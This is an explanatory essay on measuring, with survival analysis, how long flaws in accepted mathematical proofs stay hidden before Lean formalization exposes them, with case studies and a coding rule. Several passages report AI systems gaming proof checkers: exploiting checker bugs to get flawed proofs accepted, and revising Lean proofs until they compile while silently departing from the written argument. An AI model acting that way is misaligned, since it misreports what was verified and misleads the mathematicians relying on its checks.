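# Measuring the lag between expert acceptance of a proof and the exposure of its flaw by formalization

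## Accepted proofs, hidden flaws and the basics of survival analysis

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, step by step, from axioms and results already proved. Mathematicians read one another's proofs before relying on them, but they occasionally accept one that contains a mistake. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) describes errors that nobody noticed until many years after publication. In one case, an author relied on an incorrect result from a refereed journal and published further errors as a result.

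Another way to find such mistakes is formalization, which means translating a proof into a language such as Lean so that a program can check every logical step. Formalization sometimes reveals a flaw in a proof that experts had accepted. A flaw is a false statement or an invalid step, whether or not anyone can repair it. The lag is the time from acceptance, when experts publicly began to treat the proof as correct, to exposure, when someone publicly reported the flaw. It is hard to study because most accepted proofs have never been formalized.

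### How a proof comes to be accepted

Acceptance normally means acceptance by a journal, but many proofs circulate as preprints first, so the start date of the lag is disputable. The journal's editor sends the paper to a referee, an expert who advises on whether it is new, interesting and correct. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers, and collected about a hundred technical referee reports. Most papers get one referee. The interviewees said a referee usually spends eight to ten hours on a paper, though some recalled spending 50 hours, or working on nothing else for six weeks.

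Referees spend those hours finding the main structure of the argument and working through the steps they would not know how to do themselves, rather than reading line by line. One interviewee would open a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from past attempts at the problem that the difficulty had to be there. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully but believed the second part because it was plausible. Referees also read well-known authors less closely, at least in the areas where those authors made their names.

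Published proofs leave out routine steps on purpose, since a proof with every step written down would be too long for anyone to follow. A referee who wanted to check every line would first have to write many of them. But a flaw can be in a step that author and referee both find obvious. *A Replication Crisis in Mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who saw mistakes in his own work take years to surface. He concluded that a hard technical argument by a trusted author is hardly ever checked in detail if it resembles arguments known to be correct.

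Editors do not agree on what they want from referees. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, wrote to 27 editors and got 13 replies. Of the eleven who answered the question, six wanted referees to check all proofs in detail and five wanted them to check only some. On average, the editors estimated that 52.3% of referees check correctness well. This figure is the opinion of a handful of people, so it can't serve as an estimate of how many flaws get through. But it does suggest that editors themselves don't regard acceptance as a guarantee that a proof is correct.

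The rest of the checking happens after publication. According to Greiffenhagen's interviewees, mistakes mostly come to light when someone, often the original author, tries to use a result or prove it another way. A flaw in a paper that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely.

### What formalization adds

Lean is a proof assistant that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. The user writes the definitions and the theorem as code, then supplies a proof in steps small enough for the program to verify. Lean rejects any step that does not follow, however plausible it looks and whoever wrote it. The Simons Foundation, a funder of Lean, presents this in *From Trust to Verification* as the cure for a "trust bottleneck", in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on. Lean does not assess whether a theorem is interesting, so referees still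 have to judge that.

Translating a proof into a formal language is often enough to expose its mistakes. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, formalized the main results of a number theory paper without AI and found many errors and omissions in the informal proof. AI agents can now do much of this work too, but they also introduce errors of their own. In one run described in *LeanMarathon* (2026), agents formalized a published proof about a problem of Erdős and Graham. Most of the repairs were to the agents' own working plan, which had drifted from the paper or contained false estimates, but the agents also found one gap in the published argument. A step that fails in Lean therefore counts as an exposed flaw only after somebody traces the failure to the original text.

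A successful formalization is very strong evidence that a proof is correct, but it doesn't make this certain. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) gives two reasons. The formal definitions may not match those intended in the original paper, in which case the proof checker has verified a different theorem. Language models have also found bugs in proof checkers and used them to get flawed proofs accepted.

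The effort needed to formalize a proof matters more for the lag than either of these. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* reports that formalizing a proof by hand can take months or even years. It also describes how an AI system called Gauss turned a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, given only the paper. When checking takes that much less work, people will check different papers, and check them sooner. The date of exposure therefore depends on when somebody found the proof worth formalizing, as well as on how well its flaw was hidden.

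### The proposal

The proposal under test is that a growing lag is a warning sign that experts may be losing the ability to see flaws in newer proofs. The reasoning is that later readers will probably also miss a flaw subtle enough for a referee to miss, so if accepted flaws are becoming subtler, they should stay hidden for longer. Anyone can compute a lag from two public dates, whereas measuring directly how often experts miss flaws would require a list of all the flawed proofs they ever judged, including the ones they rejected.

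AI gives the proposal some urgency. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* warns that proofs supplied by language models are often wrong, typically in very subtle ways. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), a paper written with AI assistance, provides an example. On July 31, 2026, its author asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize the paper, and by the next day the attempt had revealed gaps in two of the arguments. Several independent AI reviews had missed these gaps. The case bears on the proposal only indirectly, because the reviewers were AI systems rather than human experts, but it shows that formalization can quickly expose flaws that repeated review has missed.

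The lag would also grow if experts read proofs as well as before but people waited longer to formalize them. We need some statistics to tell this delay apart from a decline in how well experts read.

### Events, risk sets and censoring

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event occurs. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) introduces it through cancer studies, where the event might be a relapse or a death. When such a study ends, some patients have not had the event, and nobody knows when they will. Dropping them would discard the people who did best, and counting them as having had the event on the last day would be false.

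For proofs, the event is exposure by formalization and the time origin, the moment the clock starts, is acceptance. Write T for the lag. The survival function gives the probability that a proof goes longer than t years without exposure:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The hazard is the rate at which exposures occur at time t among proofs that have had none so far:

h(t) = limit, as Δ shrinks to 0, of P(t ≤ T < t + Δ, given T ≥ t) / Δ

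If the hazard is a constant h, survival falls exponentially, S(t) = exp(−ht), and half the proofs remain after (ln 2)/h years. A hazard of 1% a year would give a half-life of about 69 years.

The risk set at time t contains the proofs that are still under observation t years after acceptance and have had no exposure. A proof is right-censored if it had no event up to the end of observation and its later outcome is unknown. A proof accepted in 2024 and still unexposed when someone collects the data in 2026 is censored at two years: its lag, if it has one, exceeds two years. (Truncation is a different problem, in which a case enters the records only because the event has already happened.)

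The standard estimate of S(t) from such data is due to Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, who published it in 1958. At each time tᵢ at which at least one exposure occurs, let dᵢ be the number of exposures and nᵢ the number of proofs in the risk set just before. Then

Ŝ(t) = product, over all tᵢ ≤ t, of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Each factor is the share of proofs in the risk set that had no flaw exposed at that moment. A censored proof counts in the denominators only until observation of it ends.

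Suppose five proofs are followed for 2, 5, 8, 10 and 10 years. Formalization exposes a flaw in the second at 5 years and in the third at 8. The other three are censored.

| Years since acceptance | Proofs at risk | Exposures | Factor | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 (one censored) | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 (two censored) | 1 | 1/2 |

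The area under the Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the average time without exposure during the first ten years, which here is 5 + 3 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/2 = 8.25 years. Averaging only the recorded lags gives (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5 years, but this ignores the other three proofs, two of which went ten years without exposure. Estimating survival as 3/5 because three of the five proofs have no exposed flaw is also a mistake, since it treats the proof with two years of follow-up as if it had been followed for ten.

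Five proofs are too few for a precise estimate. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate the uncertainty of a Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives the final value of 1/2 a standard error of 1/4, so a rough 95% interval runs from about 0 to about 1.

The estimate also rests on the assumption that censored subjects have the same prospects as those the study continues to follow, which the abstract of *Survival analysis part I* states for patients. Statisticians call such censoring uninformative. For proofs, the assumption is plausible if censoring happens only because data collection ended on a certain day, but much less plausible if proofs leave the study for reasons connected with their quality.

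### Why proofs are unlike patients

In a survival study of patients, the event is a change in the patient, such as death. Here the event is somebody finding a flaw that has been in the proof from the first day. The hazard therefore depends both on how hard the flaw is to see and on how many people are formalizing proofs and which proofs they choose.

The other oddity is that most proofs have no flaw to detect, at least if the literature is as sound as mathematicians believe. In a study of deaths, everyone eventually has the event, but a correct proof never will. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accepted proofs are flawed, and formalizers eventually work through all 1,000 and find every flaw. The survival curve then drops to 95% and stays there, so the 1,000 proofs have no median lag, although the 50 flawed ones do. Until the formalizers finish, the correct proofs they haven't reached look the same in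 the data as the flawed ones they haven't reached. In the five-proof example, each of the two proofs followed for ten years could be correct or flawed.

The expert miss rate is the probability that experts accept a proof, given that it is flawed. The flawed share is the proportion of accepted proofs that are flawed. A formula links the two, but the flawed share can rise while the miss rate stays the same, for instance if authors submit a larger proportion of flawed proofs.

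### Two precedents and a gap

The closest methodological precedent comes from machine learning. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reimplement the methods of 255 papers without looking at the original code. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5%, and recorded each result as a success or a failure. A year later, in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2020) studied how long each success had taken. He took start dates from his reference manager and found end dates for 90 of the 162 in the history of his public code. He treated the failures as right-censored, reasoning that more effort might have worked. He had no record of the time spent on them, so he assigned each one 218.8 days, the average for the successes. The results were qualitatively the same when he used the median of 53.5 days instead.

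Raff then fitted a Cox model, a regression in which each feature of a paper multiplies a common baseline hazard by some factor. For papers with "Excellent" readability the factor was 4.46, which he interprets as a 4.46-fold cut in reproduction time. But the factor is a ratio of hazards, and it implies that cut in time only if the hazard is constant. The readability score is also partly circular, because it counts how many readings he needed before he had an implementation. The model ordered pairs of papers correctly 73% of the time, and a more flexible version based on decision trees did so 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

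His results on trends are the most instructive for proofs. A paper's year of publication made no difference to whether he could reproduce it or, in the simple Cox model, to how long that took. In the flexible model, however, reproduction time had been rising since 2005. Whether the data show a trend therefore depends on the model, and all the data come from one person's efforts over eight years. Raff calls the results initial evidence. He also measured time from when he began work on a paper, whereas the lag for a proof is measured from acceptance, when quite possibly nobody is checking it.

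The other precedent concerns mathematics itself. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page by Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, plots a Kaplan–Meier curve for conjectures. The group took the conjectures it found on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved, and updated the list in 2020. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the survival curve closely, which corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.6% a year. The fit leaves out the last point, at 750 years, because estimated survival there was zero, which the spreadsheet function could not handle.

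The page describes its biases. Wikipedia lists the conjectures that people remember, and people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was solved, or any conjecture that was unusually hard. A list of famous flawed proofs would have the same weakness, probably in a worse form, because it would leave out every flaw that nobody has found, whereas a list of conjectures can include famous unsolved ones.

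Nobody seems to have applied survival analysis to errors in proofs, though this is based on a single search of preprints. The nearest work is Rivin's *From Euler to Today* (2025), which ran an automated system over more than 65,000 papers from a preprint server. The system reported errors in 6.1% of 3,720 papers in category theory and 11.4% of those in dynamical systems. These percentages measure how often a program flagged errors, in papers that a journal may or may not have accepted. They come without dates of discovery, so they can't be used to compute a lag.

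## When the clock starts and what stops it

Computing a lag requires choosing a start date, deciding whether the problem found is really a flaw, and choosing an end date. None of these choices is obvious, and even the year given for a well-known paper can be wrong by a decade.

### Possible start dates

Suppose an author posts a proof as a preprint in January 2020. A journal accepts it in July 2022 and publishes it in January 2023, and another mathematician first builds on it in January 2024. If formalization exposes a flaw in July 2026, the lag is 6.5, 4, 3.5 or 2.5 years, depending on which of these events starts the clock.

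The preprint date is easy to find, but on that day only the author has vouched for the proof. A lag counted from the preprint also includes the refereeing, so it would grow if referees became slower, even if they missed no more flaws. The publication date depends on the journal's backlog. The date when someone else first relies on the result is perhaps closest to what mathematicians mean by accepting it, particularly in fields where people work from preprints. But a citation doesn't always show reliance, and a proof that nobody uses would never get a start date.

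The date of journal acceptance is the best default start date because experts made a decision on that particular day. If it is missing, the publication date can replace it, but the measured lag will then be too short by the time between acceptance and publication.

Some proofs have no start date. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript and a Lean repository claiming to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Until a journal accepts the manuscript, a flaw in it would have no lag to measure, however many people have read it.

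### Grades of flaw

Flaws range from false theorems to small slips. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists published proofs that turned out to be wrong, most of them caught by human readers, and includes examples of the more serious flaws.

A **false theorem** is a main result that is untrue. For example, Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem in 1961 that many people used, and Amnon Neeman outlined a counterexample in 2002. A **false lemma** is an intermediate statement that is untrue, though the theorem may still hold. An **unproved assumption** is a statement that the proof needs but the author does not prove, and that does not follow from the theorem's hypotheses. A **repairable slip** is an invalid step that a reader can replace without changing any statement in the paper.

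These grades overlap, because "repairable" describes whether the proof can be fixed, while the other three describe what is wrong with it. A coder should therefore give the most serious grade that applies, and record separately whether the theorem is now true, false or open. "Open" is needed for cases like Semyon Alesker's 2007 retraction of a theorem that the *Annals of Mathematics* had published in 1999, in which he wrote, "We do not know if Theorem A is true".

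An omitted detail is not a flaw. Unlike a slip, it leaves everything on the page correct, and a specialist can fill the gap from the paper's own hypotheses and known results. Formalizers have to deal with every slip and gap but need not report them. Counting slips and gaps as flaws would therefore make the number of exposed flaws jump if formalizers began to publish complete lists, even if the proofs were no different.

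### Possible end dates

The first failure of a formal step happens at an exact time, which a computer may have logged, but nobody knows at that moment whether the paper or its formal translation is at fault. A private report to the author comes next, and usually leaves no public record. For instance, Julien Duval noticed a flaw in a 1970 paper by Baker, and when Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith described it in 2018, they dated his observation only as "recently".

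The date of an erratum depends on how quickly authors and journals act. In 2018, Bernstein and Edoardo Persichetti gave counterexamples to two theorems in a 2017 cryptography paper, under an assumption they called plausible. The online version of the 2017 paper gained an erratum in 2021. By calendar year, the lag is one year if the clock stops at the public report and four if it stops at the erratum. Many flaws may never get an erratum, and they would count as undiscovered if only an erratum could stop the clock.

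The public report is therefore the best place to stop the clock, because anyone can check its date and other mathematicians can act on it from that day. The coder also has to record how the flaw was found. Human readers found the flaws in the Baker and cryptography papers, so neither paper has a lag to exposure by formalization.

### Roby's lemma

Norbert Roby worked on divided powers, which replace the expressions xⁿ/n! where division by n! may be impossible. A divided power structure is a family of maps that behave like these expressions. Roby constructed the universal divided power algebra, from which every other algebra of this kind can be obtained in a unique way. This algebra is used in crystalline cohomology, an important tool in arithmetic geometry.

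In *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025) report that Roby's original 1965 construction contains a mistake in the proof of Lemma 8, where Roby misquoted an isomorphism describing what happens when one ring of coefficients replaces another. Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus later sketched a different proof that avoids the problem, so the theorem still holds.

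The discovery came out of a project that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started with colleagues to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard described the error on his blog on December 11, 2024. Later that month, in *Article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof"*, Wheeler (2024) passed on a summary of New Scientist's report to a mailing list for people who formalize mathematics.

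Bernstein's entry on the case cites Buzzard but dates Roby's paper to 1976, which is almost certainly wrong. The bibliography of *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025) lists Berthelot's book on crystalline cohomology under 1974, and that theory already needed the universal divided power algebra, so the construction can't have first appeared in 1976. New Scientist's "60-year-old proof" also fits 1965, whereas a proof from 1976 would be 48 years old.

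| What starts the clock | Year | Years to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roby's construction appears | 1965 | 59 |
| Berthelot's book relies on the algebra | 1974 | 50 |
| Bernstein's date for Roby's paper | 1976 | 48 |

The wrong year takes 11 years off the lag. In a sample of five exposed flaws, this one mistake would lower the average by 2.2 years, which could easily create or hide a trend. The choice of end date matters much less here. Using the paper by Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández instead of Buzzard's post adds one year. Because the start is known only to the year, the lag is between about 58.9 and 59.9 years.

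The grade is also slightly uncertain. In Bernstein's summary, Lemma 8 "seems to be false", which would make this a false lemma under a true theorem. If the lemma turned out to be true, the flaw would be a repairable slip. Bernstein also mentions errors in an appendix that Berthelot and Ogus published in 1978. Their sketch could still avoid Roby's mistake, since these could be different errors, but those would belong to a separate record whose clock starts in 1978.

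### Aumann's assumption

Robert Aumann proved a theorem in 1976 about two people who start with the same probabilities and then receive different information. Roughly, as LessWrong's *Aumann's agreement theorem* explains, if both are ideal Bayesian reasoners and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on.

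The proof is short. Each person's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, and the person knows only which cell contains the true state. Let P be the smallest set around the true state that is a union of the first person's cells and also a union of the second person's. Common knowledge implies that the first person gives the event A the same probability, q₁, in every one of their cells inside P. Adding up over those cells gives

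p(A ∩ P) = q₁ · p(P)

The second person's cells give p(A ∩ P) = q₂ · p(P) in the same way. If p(P) is positive, q₁ and q₂ are equal.

In early 2026, Axiom Math's AI system for writing Lean proofs flagged a gap in the proof of Aumann's agreement theorem. According to Fortune's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), Aumann had stated an assumption but never proved it. Scott Kominers, a Harvard economist who has taught the theorem dozens of times, asked his colleagues about the gap. They were not alarmed and assumed that Aumann knew the point. Axiom Math's public repository, *Agree to Disagree*, contains a finished formalization that people cleaned up by hand. In *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson mentions the work simply as a formalization of the theorem.

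Whether this is a flaw depends on the role the assumption plays. If it is one of the theorem's hypotheses, Aumann didn't need to prove it. If he asserted it as a fact and it follows from the hypotheses by a routine argument, he omitted a detail. If it doesn't follow, the proof relies on an unproved assumption and the theorem needs another hypothesis.

The colleagues' reaction suggests that the proof only omitted a detail. The finished formalization is weaker evidence of this, because a formalizer can always complete a proof by adding the missing hypothesis to the theorem. Calling the proof broken is premature until someone settles the matter by comparing the hypotheses in Lean with those in the 1976 paper.

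In *Events Concerning Knowledge*, Green (2010) may have already reported the gap that Axiom's system flagged. Green argued that the theorem does not apply to uncountable information partitions, which are divisions into more cells than can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The proof's adding-up step cannot be used in that case. Even so, a limit on a theorem's scope is a flaw only if the author claimed the wider scope. A later paper that applied the theorem outside its scope would have its own flaw.

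The coder's decision therefore determines whether Aumann's proof counts as a flaw exposed after 50 years or as a proof that passed a formal check after 50 years. If Green had already reported the same gap, it was first exposed after 34 years, and not by formalization.

### How formalization can give the wrong verdict

Contrary to a saying among Lean users, a failed step in a formalization does not always expose a flaw in the proof, because the mistake is often the formalizer's. Carina Hong, Axiom's chief executive, told Fortune about the saying: "Every time a proof cannot be formalized, the proof is wrong."

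*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, from which contributors have removed 291 misformalizations, meaning formal statements that did not match the intended ones. The paper classifies them by where the error arose. At the translation level, the informal statement was accurate and explicit, but the formalizer translated it incorrectly. At the underspecified level, the informal statement was accurate but left something out. At the source level, the informal statement itself was not what its author intended. Two kinds of translation error account for 83% of the cases. That percentage may not hold for failed steps in a proof, since these were errors in statements, most of them without proofs, but it suggests that a coder should suspect the translation first.

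Lean's conventions make it easy to mistranslate a statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and that division by zero returns zero. A true statement can become false if the translator doesn't allow for these conventions. Their automated checkers produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of five sets of Lean problems, and 398 of these findings came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong. Some of the others were false alarms, because the condition reported missing was present in a form that the checker did not recognize.

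In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives the example of writing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Any attempt to prove this version will fail, but that is no reason to doubt the published proof.

The opposite error is to count a proof as checked when nobody has checked it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of the 290, or about 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A researcher who counted every paper with compiling Lean code as checked would be wrong about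 around 38 of them. The mistake would be the researcher's, because OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

Even when the statements match, the Lean proof may use a different argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of the true theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The false proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The false proof would seem correct to anyone who looked only at the compiled code.

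The same thing can happen whenever an AI system's only target is code that compiles. The system revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, without comparing the result with the written argument. If a written step is false, the system has to depart from it to succeed. An AI system asked to formalize Roby's theorem might well find the route that Berthelot and Ogus took, and the flaw in Lemma 8 would go unnoticed.

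Bastounis and colleagues found departures of this sort in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI claims to have shown that a smooth fluid, initially at rest and pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity in finite time. Lemma 8.6 of the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of one function by the first m + 4 derivatives of another, F:

‖N⁻¹F‖ (m derivatives) ≤ C · ‖F‖ (m + 4 derivatives)

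Here N is a differential operator and N⁻¹ is its inverse. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5 derivatives of F. In the written argument, inverting N loses one power of decay in the frequency k, so four extra derivatives leave terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³, whose sum over two-dimensional frequencies is finite. The Lean proof sums terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻⁴, which requires one more derivative. Its bound is therefore weaker, and verifying it does not verify the bound in the paper.

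The other example is inequality (10.19), which bounds a term involving pressure. The written bound depends only on the velocity's size, while the Lean bound also depends on the velocity's gradient, and the two arguments differ in substance.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and the mismatches do not cast doubt on the theorem. *Formal Conjectures* notes that OpenAI proved a formal statement from that collection, changing only details such as notation and imports. Scientific American's report that Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness" is therefore fairly well supported, if "its" refers to the theorem. But a lemma or a step in the manuscript can also be flawed, and the Lean code does not check those parts.

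Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. This limits any single method meant to work on every text. People can still compare a particular proof with its Lean version, although by their own account this is delicate and very slow.

Finally, the checker may have a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes one in the kernel, the small part of Lean that makes the final check of every proof. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. The kernel did not check certain arguments in definitions of nested data types, so it could accept an invalid term. Lean's developers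 pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, had accepted the same file because of a different bug. The latest version no longer had that bug and would have caught the error. Only code that sent definitions directly to the kernel could exploit the Lean bug. Someone formalizing a paper in the ordinary way is unlikely to do this by accident, but an AI system searching for anything that Lean will accept might do it. The result could be a bogus proof that hides a flaw or a bogus disproof that seems to expose one.

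### What the errors do to the numbers

Formalization is an imperfect test, like the medical tests epidemiologists study. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a flawed proof, and its specificity is the probability that it does not flag a sound one. Nobody has good estimates of either, so this example uses invented values: 2% of proofs are flawed, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99%. Among 10,000 formalized proofs, we would expect 200 flawed ones, of which formalization flags 180, and 9,800 sound ones, of which it flags 98.

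| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not flawed | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Formalization flags 2.78% of the proofs, and 98 of the 278 flags, about 35%, are false. Even with a specificity of 99%, many flags are false because sound proofs outnumber flawed ones 49 to 1.

Let f be the flagged share, π the flawed share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flags come from both rows of the table:

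f = π · Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is:

π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the numbers above, π = (0.0278 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0178 / 0.89 = 0.02, which matches the true value of 2%.

The correction depends on accurate values for sensitivity and specificity. Suppose AI systems begin to repair false steps silently and sensitivity drops to 60%. The flagged share falls to 2.18%, and an analyst who still assumes 90% will estimate a flawed share of 1.33%. The literature would seem to have improved by a third although it hadn't changed. If sensitivity stays at 90% but specificity is 98% instead of 99%, the same analyst will estimate 3.1%. Chance adds more uncertainty. With 1,000 formalized proofs instead of 10,000, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 3.1%,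 even if sensitivity and specificity are known exactly.

The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects a proportion but doesn't show which flags are false, which seriously limits its use in a study of lags. Suppose the 180 genuine flaws have an average lag of 20 years, and the 98 soundly proved papers with false flags were on average 8 years old when someone formalized them. The average over all 278 flags is then 15.8 years. To recover the 20-year figure, someone has to trace each flag back to the paper. Tracing also shows how many flags are false, which helps to estimate specificity. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because someone has to plant known flaws in proofs before formalization or reread a sample of the proofs that passed.

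### A coding rule

Two people who apply the following rule separately should usually produce the same record.

1. Make one record for each accepted paper. If formalization exposes several flaws in it, as it may have done in some of the papers behind Axiom's 30-odd counterexamples to claims about finite simple groups, use the first one made public. If several appear in the same report, use the most serious.
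2. Start the clock at journal acceptance. If that date is unknown, use publication and mark the record. Leave out papers that no journal has accepted.
3. Find the passage in the accepted version that corresponds to the failed formal step, and copy both into the record. If the passage is correct and the Lean version says something else, code a translation error.
4. If everything in the passage is true and a specialist can fill the gap from the paper's hypotheses and results known at the time, without changing any statement, code an omitted detail. Otherwise code a flaw.
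5. Grade the flaw with the first description that fits: false theorem, false lemma, unproved assumption, repairable slip. Record whether the theorem is now true, false or open.
6. Stop the clock at the first dated public document that identifies the flaw. If a date is known only to the month or year, record the earliest and latest possible lag.
7. Record whether formalization or something else first brought the flaw to light.
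8. Code a paper as "checked, no flaw" only if the Lean statement matches the main theorem and the Lean proof follows the written one lemma by lemma. If only the statement matches, code "theorem checked, proof unchecked" and keep the paper in the risk set.
9. If the evidence does not settle a step, code "undecided" and note what would settle it.

Roby's paper counts as a false lemma used to prove a true theorem. Its lag is 58.9 to 59.9 years, marked because it is counted from publication instead of acceptance. Aumann's paper stays undecided at step 4 until someone compares the two sets of hypotheses.

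The coders should also measure how often they agree, but raw agreement can overstate their reliability. If each calls 90% of failed steps translation errors, they would agree on 82% of cases by chance, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement and divides the result by its maximum possible value. Coders who agree on 94% of cases would score (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

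## What the recorded cases and mass formalizations show

Mathematicians have listed known errors for years, and formalizers have reported a few flaws one at a time. In 2026, AI companies also began to formalize whole bodies of literature within weeks, so we can now ask what proportion of the works checked were flawed.

### Lists of known errors

In 2014, subscribers to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list discussed whether formalization had ever revealed a significant error in a proof. Chow (2020) recalls in *Errors discovered as a result of formalization* that there seemed to be no examples at the time. By January 2020 he knew of two that convinced him, both from answers to a question on MathOverflow, a forum for mathematicians. Paulson (2020), writing under the same title a day after Chow, added a flaw in a physics paper with nearly a thousand citations.

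The proofs formalized before 2014 were not necessarily all in order. In an exchange with Paulson on a mailing list for users of the proof assistant Isabelle, Eberl wrote that formalizing any non-trivial proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases, and that this was "at most a slight exaggeration". The earlier discussion covered only significant errors, whereas Eberl meant errors of every size. Depending on whether minor errors count, the same history of formalization contains either nearly one error per proof or none before 2014.

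The mailing list and the MathOverflow page grew because people wrote in with cases they remembered. Nobody writes in about a proof that passed, so neither collection can be used to calculate an error rate. Wikipedia's list of incomplete proofs has the same limitation. Its volunteer editors add cases that somebody has already written about, and Bernstein complains that they focus on old examples, which can give the impression that the problem has disappeared. His own list is meant to include newer ones, but he doesn't claim that it is complete, and it also leaves out proofs that survived a check.

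Excluding cases that came from formalization or AI, fourteen entries from 2002 onwards in Bernstein's list give both the year of a flawed paper and the year of a source that describes the flaw. The gaps range from 1 to 48 years, with a median of 10.5. Some of the true lags are probably shorter, because Bernstein warns that someone may have noticed the error before the source he cites was published. Six of the fourteen papers are about cryptography, his own field, where a flawed proof may attract people who want to break the system it was meant to prove secure.

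Many known errors are never listed. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that mathematicians rarely correct mistakes in public, and that corrections survive as folklore in the community. A member of a Lean forum described a correction that left some proofs incomplete in a paper with over 100 citations, and wondered whose job it was to check the damage. In the replies, Van de Velde, Stephan and colleagues (2026) feared that it was nobody's, and noted that medicine has a searchable database of retractions. Kevin Buzzard answered that mathematics has errata, but that one very senior person in his field usually prints the errata to each paper at the end of the next one.

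Castillo-Ramirez also gives a rare count that includes papers with no reported error. Over a few months, he used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. If "a few dozen" means between 24 and 48, the share is between 10% and 21%. But he chose papers from areas that interested him, and he had doubted a calculation in at least one, his own 2023 paper, for some time. The count also leaves out any mistakes the AI missed. The AI read the papers instead of formalizing them, so none of the five flaws has a lag in the sense used here.

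### Flaws with two dates

Far fewer flaws were exposed by formalization and have usable dates for both acceptance and exposure. One is the flaw in Roby's lemma, with a lag of 59 years. Another concerns the Morse lemma for Gromov-hyperbolic spaces, which says, roughly, that in a space with a certain kind of negative curvature, a path that is never too wasteful stays close to a shortest path. In 2013 Vladimir Shchur published a bound on how close. While formalizing the result in Isabelle, Sébastien Gouëzel found a reversed inequality that invalidated the proof. He and Shchur released a new argument in 2018, and the theorem still holds.

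The physics paper that Paulson mentioned is "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies", which Jens Eisert, Martin Wilkens and Maciej Lewenstein published in 1999. One part covers a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which only one player can make quantum moves. The paper claims that this player has a "miracle move" that always brings a large reward. In November 2019 Anthony Bordg, then a postdoc of Paulson's, and Yijun He reported that the move does not always bring a large reward.

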